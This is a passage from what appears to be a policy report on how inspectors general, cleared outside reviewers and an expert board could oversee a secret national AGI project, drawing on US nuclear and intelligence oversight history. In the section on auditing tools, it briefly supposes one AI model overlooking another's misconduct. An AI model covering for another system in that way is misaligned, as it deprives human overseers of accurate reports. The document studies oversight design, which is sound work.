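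| Secretary of Energy | Access to certain restricted nuclear data and intelligence | Protecting national security or preventing significant harm to it | A statement from the inspector general, who gets written reasons from the secretary within 7 days |

There are good reasons to give an agency head some power to stop an inspector general's inquiry. An audit team that arrives in the middle of an operation could expose an agent, and the agency head is the person who knows that. But the agency head also decides whether the test for using the power is met, even when the inquiry concerns his own conduct. Congress learns that he has stopped an inquiry and why, but not what the inspector general would have found.

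A CIA director who stopped an inquiry on 1 March would have to explain the decision to the committees by 8 March, while a defence secretary who did the same could lawfully wait until the end of April.

### Urgent concerns

Employees can also use the inspector general to get a classified complaint to Congress. The procedure covers an "urgent concern", which means a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal against someone who reported one. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets out the steps, as Congress amended them in December 2024:

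1. The employee reports the concern to an inspector general in writing and confirms that she intends to tell Congress.
2. The inspector general has 14 days from that confirmation to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the agency head.
3. The agency head has 7 days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and get his directions on how to do so securely.

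No court can review what the inspector general or the agency head does under these rules. The agency head decides for himself whether he has a conflict of interest. If he thinks he does, he returns the complaint, and it goes to the Director of National Intelligence instead. The fourth step also has no deadline for the agency head to give directions.

The definition could exclude many people on an AGI project. A researcher at an Energy Department laboratory who trains a general-purpose model may not be working on an "intelligence activity". A director could also dismiss a dispute over whether a 3% risk is acceptable as a difference of opinion about policy. A complaint that the project had broken its own risk limit or given Congress a false figure would be much harder to dismiss that way.

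### The CIA's interrogation programme

John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began reviewing the agency's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects in January 2003, after CIA officers told him about a prisoner's death and about unauthorised methods. His staff interviewed more than 100 people and read tens of thousands of pages. They also watched the agency's videotapes of interrogations and counted at least 83 uses of the waterboard on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah.

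Helgerson finished his report in May 2004. He found that interrogators had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and that they used the waterboard more often, and with more water, than the Justice Department had assumed when it approved the technique. The CIA's medical office told his team that nobody had consulted it about the risks beforehand, and that the safety argument relied on American military training that was too different from the CIA's practice to be of much use. An AGI project's safety case could fail in the same way if the builders tested a model under one set of conditions and then used it under another.

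To discover all this, his staff needed the tapes, the legal opinion and the right to ask the medical office what it thought, but they didn't need to be doctors. Direct access to the tapes proved especially important because the CIA destroyed them in November 2005.

The report led George Tenet, the CIA director, to suspend the harshest techniques within weeks while lawyers reviewed them. But the Justice Department then wrote new opinions, and the programme continued in some form until President Obama ended it in January 2009. At first only the leaders of the intelligence committees could read the report, and the public did not see most of it until August 2009.

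In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, had Robert Deitz, one of his senior aides, investigate Helgerson's office after CIA officers complained that its investigations were slow and unfair. Senators objected that the director was investigating the official responsible for investigating the agency. Early in 2008 Hayden announced that Helgerson had agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about the office and an official to check the quality of its work.

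Some of these changes were reasonable, since people under investigation deserve fair treatment and a prompt answer. Hayden never used his legal power to stop an inquiry, which would have required him to explain himself to Congress within a week. But every investigator in the office knew that the director had sent an aide to examine their work, and that alone could have made them more cautious.

### Two complaints that reached Congress late

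On 12 August 2019 a CIA officer filed an urgent concern about President Trump, who had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a leading candidate to run against him. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

Maguire should have forwarded the complaint by 2 September. He consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. Atkinson disagreed, and on 9 September he told the committees that the complaint existed but did not describe it. The story became public, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him the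 following February.

Trump removed Inspector General Atkinson in April 2020, saying he no longer had confidence in him. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress. Trump gave the notice but immediately put Atkinson on leave, which kept him from working during those 30 days.

Congress responded by giving inspectors general sole authority, in a later intelligence act, to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern (Congressional Research Service, 2021). In December 2022 it also required the president to give "detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general, and barred him from putting one on leave during the notice period unless the official's presence posed a threat. The argument about Atkinson himself has continued. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), ODNI accused him of aggressively promoting the whistleblower's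 account.

A complaint against Gabbard herself took much longer to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report "for political purposes", and that an intelligence agency's lawyer had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Tamara Johnson, then the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations, if true, would be an urgent concern. On 9 June she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026).

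The employee still wanted to tell Congress and needed Gabbard's directions on how to do it securely. The inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month. Gabbard's general counsel told Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October, that the complaint's complicated classification had caused the delay. In December, Gabbard told Fox that she had not known about the request.

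Fox made the complaint available on 2 February 2026, more than eight months after the employee had filed it. Only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, could see it. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the committees' senior Democrats, wrote to Gabbard three weeks later. In the letter, which Warner's office published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), they objected that the employee still had no security directions and that Gabbard's office had cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the intelligence report behind the complaint.

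The complaint may have had little merit. Klepper (2026) reported in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* that the Republican chairmen of both committees rejected it and that Fox said he would not have considered it urgent. Gabbard's office denied any wrongdoing and said that the amount of classified detail required a long legal and security review. Warner argued that the law allowed only 21 days. The law's wording partly supports him, because it requires the inspector general to forward the complaint after deciding whether it is credible, and doesn't clearly limit this to complaints he finds credible. But if the employee had to use the fourth step, Gabbard had no deadline.

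In 2019 the executive branch had to make a legal argument for withholding a complaint, and it lost that argument within a month. In 2025 a classification problem delayed a complaint without anyone having to refuse to forward it. An AGI project's lawyers could probably find an even more complicated classification problem, so Congress should set a deadline for directions on how to send a complaint securely, and let the employee use a standard secure route if the deadline passes.

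### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump did not follow Congress's new rules on removal in their first big test. On 24 January 2025 he dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that they received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". Congress did not receive the required 30 days' notice or case-specific reasons.

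Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. On 24 September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. To be reinstated by her order, they had to show harm that could not be repaired later. Reyes held that being unable to do their jobs for 30 days was not harm of that kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She added that Trump could dismiss them again if they returned, The Washington Times (2025) reported. She then put the case on hold, according to Spector's Reuters report.

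The judge was weighing harm to the officials, for whom a lost month may be reparable. That month could matter far more to the safety of an AGI project. With 30 days' warning, an inspector general could finish a report, send it to the committees and tell them which records to ask for. If the president can skip the notice and face only a ruling eight months later, Congress can't count on the inspector general having that time.

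Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, describes lawmakers from both parties who feared that new measures at the Pentagon and the White House budget office would discourage whistleblowers and watchdogs. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reports that by June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had withheld money from the council that coordinates their work. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, describe cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

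Even so, after the Pentagon lost its inspector general, an acting one led an inquiry that found against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The office reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned air strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, and had created a risk to American forces. Hegseth called the report a total exoneration. He could have tried to stop the inquiry on national security grounds.

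But this inquiry was easier to carry out than one into a secret project would be. An official had added a magazine editor to the chat by mistake, and the editor had already published the messages. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had also asked for the inquiry, so stopping it would have badly hurt Hegseth politically. An inquiry that no outsider knew about would not have that protection.

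### Timber Wind

In the late 1980s the Pentagon began developing a nuclear-powered rocket called Timber Wind as part of its missile defence programme. The project was an unacknowledged special access programme, and leaked documents made it public in 1991. The documents included a government estimate that a proposed test flight had a 1 in 2,325 chance of crashing in New Zealand.

The Federation of American Scientists, a private research group, then complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about the secrecy. According to the group's *DoD Inspector General Takes on Classification Oversight*, the inspector general found in December 1992 that the decision to use special access rules "was not adequately justified", and that officials had protected some information for reasons unrelated to national security. The programme later ended.

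Timber Wind is encouraging because an inspector general gained access to one of the Pentagon's most restricted programmes and concluded that its managers had misused secrecy. A similar finding in an AGI project could help its other safeguards, since more cleared reviewers could examine the work if managers had to open a compartment they could not justify.

However, the inspector general acted only after an outsider complained, and the outsider knew about Timber Wind only because of a leak. The complaint and the answer also concerned secrecy rather than whether the rocket was safe to fly. The Federation of American Scientists later pointed out in *Inspectors General Assess Agency Classification Activity* that reviews of classification can set inspectors general against the senior officials who make the decisions. It noted that at the Justice Department, the attorney general is also the final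 interpreter of the president's order on classification, so he could declare his own decisions correct.

### What auditors know about AI

Inspectors general mostly check whether an agency has followed its rules and spent its money properly. By law, the intelligence community's inspector general must have experience in intelligence or national security and proven ability in a field such as accounting, law or investigation, but does not need technical knowledge.

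The Energy Department's inspector general, Teri Donaldson, audited AI in the department's intelligence office in 2024. Congress had ordered the audit in a law intended to speed up the intelligence agencies' use of AI. Her report, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), measures the intelligence office against 13 of the law's requirements. The department was directly responsible for two of them. It had appointed a senior official for AI but had not sent Congress a report due in June 2023. It was still waiting for the Director of National Intelligence to act on most of the others.

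The auditors recommended that the office finish its late report, keep seeking money for AI, and train officials. They noted that adopting AI safely would need safeguards, and the office's chief information officer told them that he had no experience implementing AI and would rely on ordinary computer controls. The auditors interviewed officials and read documents but did not test a model. The audit also excluded AI that the national laboratories build for other intelligence agencies, and that work might well include a classified frontier model.

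Congress set the question that the auditors answered, so it would be unfair to blame them for answering it. The audit is still a useful warning, because an AGI project could pass a similar one by appointing an official and filing its reports on time. Donaldson lost her job in the January dismissals, less than seven weeks after she signed the audit.

An inspector general can hire outside help, but the intelligence community's inspector general may pay consultants no more per day than the top of the ordinary civil service scale, equivalent to roughly $165,000 a year. Leading AI researchers can earn many times that. The inspector general may also sign contracts for studies, which could avoid the pay limit, but would then need staff who could judge the quality of those studies.

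In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that show reviewers what a government AI system received, produced and did before officials made a decision. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible.

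AI auditing tools could be very useful to inspectors general, since a few auditors can't read millions of lines of logs. The tools would mainly help reconstruct how officials had used an AI system, rather than judge whether the system itself is safe. If OpenAI were a contractor on a national AGI project and an inspector general used one of its models to examine another, both might have the same fault, or the first might overlook the second's misconduct. Inspectors general should at least repeat important checks with a tool from a different developer.

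### A special inspector general

The audit team in Hastings-Woodhouse's blueprint might work under a special inspector general, who could have expertise in AI and no other agency to oversee. Congress has created special inspectors general before, when it was spending a lot of money quickly.

In 2008 Congress set up a special inspector general for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and another for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which rescued banks in the financial crisis. The Afghanistan office followed American aid across several departments and published quarterly reports. The bank rescue office employed criminal investigators, whose cases led to hundreds of convictions. Both offices could follow a problem from one agency to another, which would also help with an AGI project shared among the Pentagon, the Energy Department and private companies.

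Both offices also had difficulties that an AGI project could expect. The first special inspector general for Afghanistan, Arnold Fields, resigned in 2011 after reviewers and senators found his office's early work weak. In 2009 the Treasury asked the Justice Department whether the Treasury secretary had authority over Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for the bank rescue, who was trying to get documents from the Treasury. It later withdrew the question. Military commanders in Afghanistan classified figures on Afghan forces that the special inspector general had been publishing. In January 2025 Trump dismissed John Sopko, who had run the Afghanistan office since 2012, along with other officials.

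An earlier inspector general's office, for Iraq, had a better way to handle secrets. Its founding law, preserved in the U.S. Code, let the president omit material from the office's reports for national security reasons but required him to publish a notice each time. Omitting a paragraph from a report does much less damage than stopping an investigation. For an AGI project, Congress could drop the power to stop investigations and let the president withhold particular details from particular readers, with immediate notice to the intelligence committees.

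Congress would have to create the office early, because the Afghanistan office took years to become effective and an AGI project might make its most important decisions in its first few months. A special inspector general would also compete with the project's own evaluators for a small group of experts, but it would need only a few of them because it would not have to repeat the whole evaluation. Perhaps twenty good engineers, on loan from universities and other agencies for a year or two, would be enough to rerun a sample of the project's tests and check its logs.

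### The inspector general in the running case

Suppose the project in the running case belongs to the Pentagon, and the director has decided to deploy the model in two weeks despite the evaluator's 3% estimate. The evaluator files an urgent concern on the first day. The inspector general has until day 14 to decide whether it is credible, and the defence secretary has until day 21 to send it to Congress. If both use all their time, the model will have been writing research code for a week before any member of Congress reads the complaint.

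The inspector general could also open an audit immediately. If the secretary stopped it on day 3, the inspector general would have until day 33 to tell Congress, and the secretary's reasons might not arrive until day 63. These are maximum periods. The inspector general could write to the committees on day 3, but one worried about being dismissed could lawfully wait until day 33.

If the audit went ahead, the auditors probably couldn't tell whether the 3% estimate was right. But they could check the project's records to see whether the 1% limit was still in force, whether anyone had changed the definition of a serious failure after seeing the test results, and whether the evaluator had received all the logs she asked for. They could also ask the director to show them who had approved an exception to the limit. If nobody had, they could report that to the secretary and the committees before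 day 14 without settling the argument about the model.

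## Outside reviewers with security clearances

Auditors can check a project's records, but a second opinion on the evaluator's 3% estimate must come from people who understand frontier models and have no stake in this one. A cleared outside reviewer is an expert who is not on the project's staff but holds the clearances needed to examine the project.

Governments have used outside reviewers with security clearances in several ways. A one-off panel answers a single question and disbands. A standing advisory group lasts for decades and takes new questions from agencies each year. A statutory board is a small agency whose powers Congress has written into law. Embedded assessors work alongside an organisation's staff for months or years.

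| Form | Example | Who picks the members | Who grants and can revoke access | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off panel | Drell panel on nuclear weapons safety | A congressional committee | Executive branch | The committee, and the public for the unclassified part |
| Standing advisory group | JASON | Its existing members | Executive branch | The agency that ordered the study |
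| Statutory board | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with Senate confirmation | Executive branch | The energy secretary, Congress and usually the public |
| Embedded assessors | METR at Anthropic | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | The company | The company, then the public after redaction |

The main weakness of embedding outside assessors in a classified project is that they would need government clearances too, so the executive branch could end any outsider's review by revoking her clearance.

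The US government has revoked the clearance of a reviewer whose advice it had rejected. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission under a 1946 law, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. President Truman went ahead with the bomb. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. His past links with Communists and his lies to security officers were a large part of the case against him, but his accusers also cited his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

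### The Drell panel

In May 1990 newspapers reported that scientists at the American weapons laboratories were worried about several nuclear warheads, including the W88, which the Navy was fitting to its new Trident II missile. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said the W88 "has been found and still is found a safe weapon" and met all current safety standards.

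In June the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of American nuclear weapons, rather than leave the question to the Pentagon. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. Members of Congress let the panel decide what the review required, and the energy secretary promised full cooperation.

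The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (December 1990), included a secret section on individual weapons. The panel found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. One involved the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire on the aircraft could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force took the missile off alert bombers only in 1990, after the concern became public.

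The government's 1968 safety standards required the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident to be below one in a million. But only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical system that the panel considered necessary to meet that standard, and only a quarter had an explosive that would resist going off in a crash or fire. Within the previous three years, faster computers had let the laboratories simulate accidents in three dimensions. These simulations showed that the older two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading and that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental detonation was greater than previously believed.

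W88 warheads used the less stable kind of explosive and sat in a ring around a rocket motor that could detonate. The designers had accepted this in 1983 to preserve the missile's range. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to give up one warhead in eight, perhaps a tenth of the range, or some explosive power. Cheney had said that the warheads met the standards. The panel concluded that the government still lacked the data to analyze credibly whether they did.

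Two earlier panels had reported to the executive branch in 1985 and 1988 and made many of the same complaints. The 1985 group was distressed that officials had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. Drell's panel wanted a process that would reveal such problems without another panel. It recommended red teams for every weapon, with no members from the development team and direct access to the two cabinet secretaries. It noted that the military service that would use a weapon chaired the existing safety groups and supplied most of their members, who therefore had to consider their careers. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe.

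The results were mixed. SRAM-A never returned to alert, and the Air Force retired it. The Defense and Energy Departments set up a joint advisory committee on nuclear weapons safety, security and control, as the panel had recommended. A British defence minister confirmed to Parliament that Britain's own nuclear weapons safety committee was the model for it (Hansard, 1991). But the Navy kept the W88 with its conventional explosive. In 1992 Congress allowed a few more nuclear tests, mainly so the laboratories could add safety features, but President Clinton decided not to hold them.

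People inside the laboratories already knew most of what the panel reported, but the panel added authority and a public report. Hansard (1991) records another British minister assuring the House of Lords that all three members had testified that the American stockpile was safe. His listeners could look up the passages in which the same three said that most of the weapons did not meet modern criteria. A panel on an AGI project could serve the same purpose if its patron were outside the executive branch and its members already held clearances. It would still need time, since the Drell panel took about six months.

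### JASON

Drell was a longtime member of JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, and Townes had helped found it. About 50 members work together for several weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, on problems that agencies bring to them. In 2002 about half of the work was classified.

JASON chooses its own members, which is very unusual for a government advisory group. In late 2001 its main sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided the candidates did not meet its standards. DARPA cancelled the contract and said the group had too many physicists and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Several JASON members thought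 DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. Representative Rush Holt, himself a physicist, asked the leaders of two House committees for money to reinstate the group.

DARPA may have been partly right about the group's expertise, although JASON had by then admitted biologists, chemists and computer scientists. But a sponsor that can add three members can add more later, and Team B showed that the choice of members can do much to determine a review's findings in advance. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported that JASON found another sponsor within the Pentagon and signed a $3.3 million contract in May 2002.

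That sponsor, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, dropped JASON in the spring of 2019. Its head by then was Michael Griffin, who had overruled his safety officials before a 2006 shuttle launch when he ran NASA. The department told MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON's contract, that it needed only one study. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) describes how the news came out at a House hearing, when a congressman asked the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) about it. The NNSA, which makes and maintains American warheads, had been trying to order two JASON reports. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) reported that the cancellation left the future of both reports uncertain.

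Congress rescued the group in December 2019 by directing the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON on terms similar to the old ones, and expected a different office to manage it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). A year later it authorised $3 million for JASON's overheads. In March 2026 the Pentagon's research and engineering office gave MITRE a one-year order to support JASON, worth up to $7 million, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts. The department was also preparing to invite new bids for the support work, because the underlying contract was due to expire in August.

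JASON has survived two attempts to end its contract, both times with help from members of Congress who knew and valued its work. Secret advisers to a secret AGI project would have fewer such supporters.

JASON has less control over what happens to its findings. In the 2020s the NNSA has been spending heavily to resume large-scale production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, partly because the existing pits are getting old. Congress ordered a new JASON study of how plutonium ages, and the group finished it in March 2026 and wrote a two-page unclassified summary. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that opposes the production plan, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) that the NNSA had blacked out all of it.

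The NNSA released a summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) on 7 August but has withheld the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). The summary concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far do not call today's weapons into question. This is awkward for the NNSA, which wants to build new pits quickly. But the summary also supports establishing the capacity to make pits, in case ageing causes trouble later, and a short JASON assessment in 2019 had urged the government to restore production "expeditiously". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) emphasises the slow ageing but omits the summary's support for production capacity.

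An agency confident in its case would have had little reason to black out a summary that partly agreed with it. The episode is good evidence that a sponsor will sometimes suppress even a mild finding if it can do so with little consequence to itself. The study's existence was public knowledge because Congress had ordered it in a public law. If the director of a secret project had commissioned it, nobody outside the project would have known to ask for it.

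### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has firmer legal protection. Congress created it in 1988, after years of safety and pollution scandals at the plants that made nuclear weapons. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can inspect the Energy Department's defence nuclear facilities, hold hearings and make formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

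In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The order let officials withhold drafts and other documents from before a decision, and it routed contractors' contacts with the board through the department. The department also interpreted the board's remit as covering mainly the public outside its sites, which excluded many hazards to workers. The department said it wanted to clarify roles and to communicate consistently. Board members objected that the order conflicted with the law that created the board, and they held public hearings on it.

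Congress sided with the board in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which required the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. Congress also made clear that the board's job includes protecting workers, and required the board to report to it every six months on any requests for information that the energy secretary had refused. The department revised its order in 2020.

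The reports to Congress show both the value and the limits of such a rule. In its letter of 6 January 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote that the secretary had not formally denied it any information in the previous six months, but it raised several concerns about delays. A manager can withhold information without formally denying it by leaving a request unanswered. Congress would learn more from a rule that counted any request left unanswered for, say, ten days as a denial.

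By the time of that letter, the board had a worse problem, the loss of its quorum. It needs three members and fell to two in January 2025, losing its quorum for the second time in two years, according to GAO (2025), the office that audits agencies for Congress. *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025), in Nuclear News, reported that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term in October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. After a year without a quorum, the board can't issue formal recommendations and can only offer advice that the department doesn't have to answer, according to The Spokesman-Review.

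Congress helped to cause this. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the 2020 defence act, which secured the board's access, also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expire. Lawmakers presumably wanted fresh appointments, but the rule meant that a president could gradually empty the board without dismissing anyone, by making no nominations.

The staff continued their inspections. Shetty (2025) writes in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the board sent the Energy Department a report in October 2025 on the plutonium building at Los Alamos. The NNSA makes pits there, and Liang reports that officials hoped to speed up the work and produce 100 of them by 2028. The site was therefore under pressure to go faster while its outside safety board was too small to make a recommendation.

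The board only advises, so losing its quorum could not delay the work. The loss would have caused a delay if the law had required the board's approval.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews secret counter-terrorism programmes, so it is closer to an AGI project in subject and secrecy. The 9/11 Commission recommended such a board, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. It also has five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. They hold high clearances and have a legal right to see the intelligence agencies' records.

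The best-known report of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, published in January 2014, concerned the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed the year before. Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The NSA's defenders had called the programme essential, and only people who could read the case files were able to check that claim. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

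The NSA had been collecting the records since 2001, but the board studied the programme in depth only after Snowden's leak. The board had too few members to operate for most of its early years, and it had no full-time chairman until May 2013, a few days before the disclosures began.

On 27 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, so the board lost its quorum and could not start new inquiries or issue reports in its own name. One of the three was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and the board's only technologist. Felten and another dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued. A federal judge ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer. The law that created the board did not expressly say that a president needs a reason to remove a member,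 and after *Slaughter* such a rule would probably have given members little protection.

### A board that could say no

Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give the board of a national AGI project a power that none of these bodies has. The board could approve or forbid training a large model with more computing power than any earlier model was trained with, and using a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. It could also order technical teams to report to it.

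She wants civilians in charge, and experts who can judge a safety case for themselves. Her example of what to avoid is the Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the committee, but they were not members and their advice was not binding. Many other scientists on the Manhattan Project disagreed with what the four recommended and had to resort to petitions.

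She models appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must by law be experts. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people for that board. The board she proposes would decide easily reversed matters, such as a change to the reporting rules, by simple majority. Decisions to deploy a new model internally or to resume training after a pause would need a supermajority.

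Suppose that the board has five members, and that each has a 40% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model and an 80% chance of approving a safe one. If they make their mistakes independently, the voting rule matters a great deal:

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 32% | 6% |
| Four of five | 9% | 26% |
| Five of five | 1% | 67% |

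These figures are invented. Real members would all read the same safety case, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a stricter rule would help less than it does in the table. The stricter rule would still clearly lead to more wrong refusals. Hastings-Woodhouse reserves it for decisions that are hard to undo, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

### Leaks, scarce experts and concentrated power

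Five board members and a small staff would add little risk of leaks to a project with thousands of cleared employees. The people who gave the Soviet Union the most valuable secrets of the Manhattan Project, such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were scientists working inside it. Security officials will still object that every additional reader can leak, and someone did leak Team B's results to the press. However, reviewers don't need a copy of the model weights, because they can run tests on the project's own machines and take nothing home.

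The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a strong record in machine learning does not qualify someone to judge catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas in the field. Those least familiar with the ideas tended to worry least. She suggests recruiting from CAISI (as CAISSI was called when she wrote), from nonprofit research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from the Pentagon's testing specialists. A director could complain, with some justification, that this would fill the board with people who already fear AI. Including one or two sceptics who understood the evidence would make the board more credible.

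The Drell panel faced the same shortage in 1990, when most people who understood warheads worked for a few laboratories and contractors. It noted that anyone who planned to return to such a job could serve the government only as an adviser, and it asked Congress to relax the rule. An AGI board would face the same choice between members with conflicts of interest and members who know too little. A tolerable compromise might be to appoint people on long leaves of absence who hold no shares in AI companies and have no say over a former employer's work.

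The most serious objection is that the board would concentrate power in a few unelected experts, who could block a programme that the president considers vital and whom voters could not remove. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave diplomacy and the strategic use of AI to others. She admits the two cannot be clearly separated, because fear of a rival can affect how much risk a member will tolerate. The board would still be less dangerous with only a power to refuse than with a power to command, because it could not use the model for its own ends.

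### Research centres and allies

The government already has cleared experts outside the civil service in its federally funded research and development centres. These mostly nonprofit organisations work for an agency under long contracts, can see information that ordinary contractors are not allowed to see, and must avoid conflicts of interest. The Aerospace Corporation, which the Columbia board admired for its checks on rocket launches, runs one. Such a centre could pay AI researchers more than the civil service can and keep them cleared and ready, which would solve the practical problems of a one-off panel.

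However, an agency sponsors each centre, pays for it and receives its reports. These centres are set up to be independent of industry but are less independent of their sponsors. Los Alamos and Livermore are also federally funded research centres, and they design nuclear weapons. If the AGI project sponsored its own centre, that centre would be another internal check. A centre under another department, with a contract of at least five years and a duty to send its findings to Congress, would be much better.

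Reviewers from allied states have an advantage over American reviewers because their own governments employ and clear them, so the president cannot dismiss them. *An international project to develop AGI*, a tentative proposal from the research group Forethought, would go further and give allies part ownership of the project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Leaders from every founding member could also shut down the data centres.

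The other eight founders would hold 15% between them. With all their support, the United States would have 67%, barely enough to approve a deployment. If the remaining shareholders were opposed, one doubtful founder could block it. The author concedes that the United States might never accept the shared off switches, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

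A more modest plan would invite a few British testers, whose institute already examines American models. The United States could, however, end their access at any time. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and close cooperation did not resume until 1958. A host sometimes has good reason to end an ally's access. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, had arrived with the British team, and the Americans had relied on British assurances about him. An ally that depends on American intelligence may also be reluctant to report bad news.

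### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest working example of embedded review is at AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access much like its own employees' to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

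METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, was an early test of the arrangement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic let both findings stand but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

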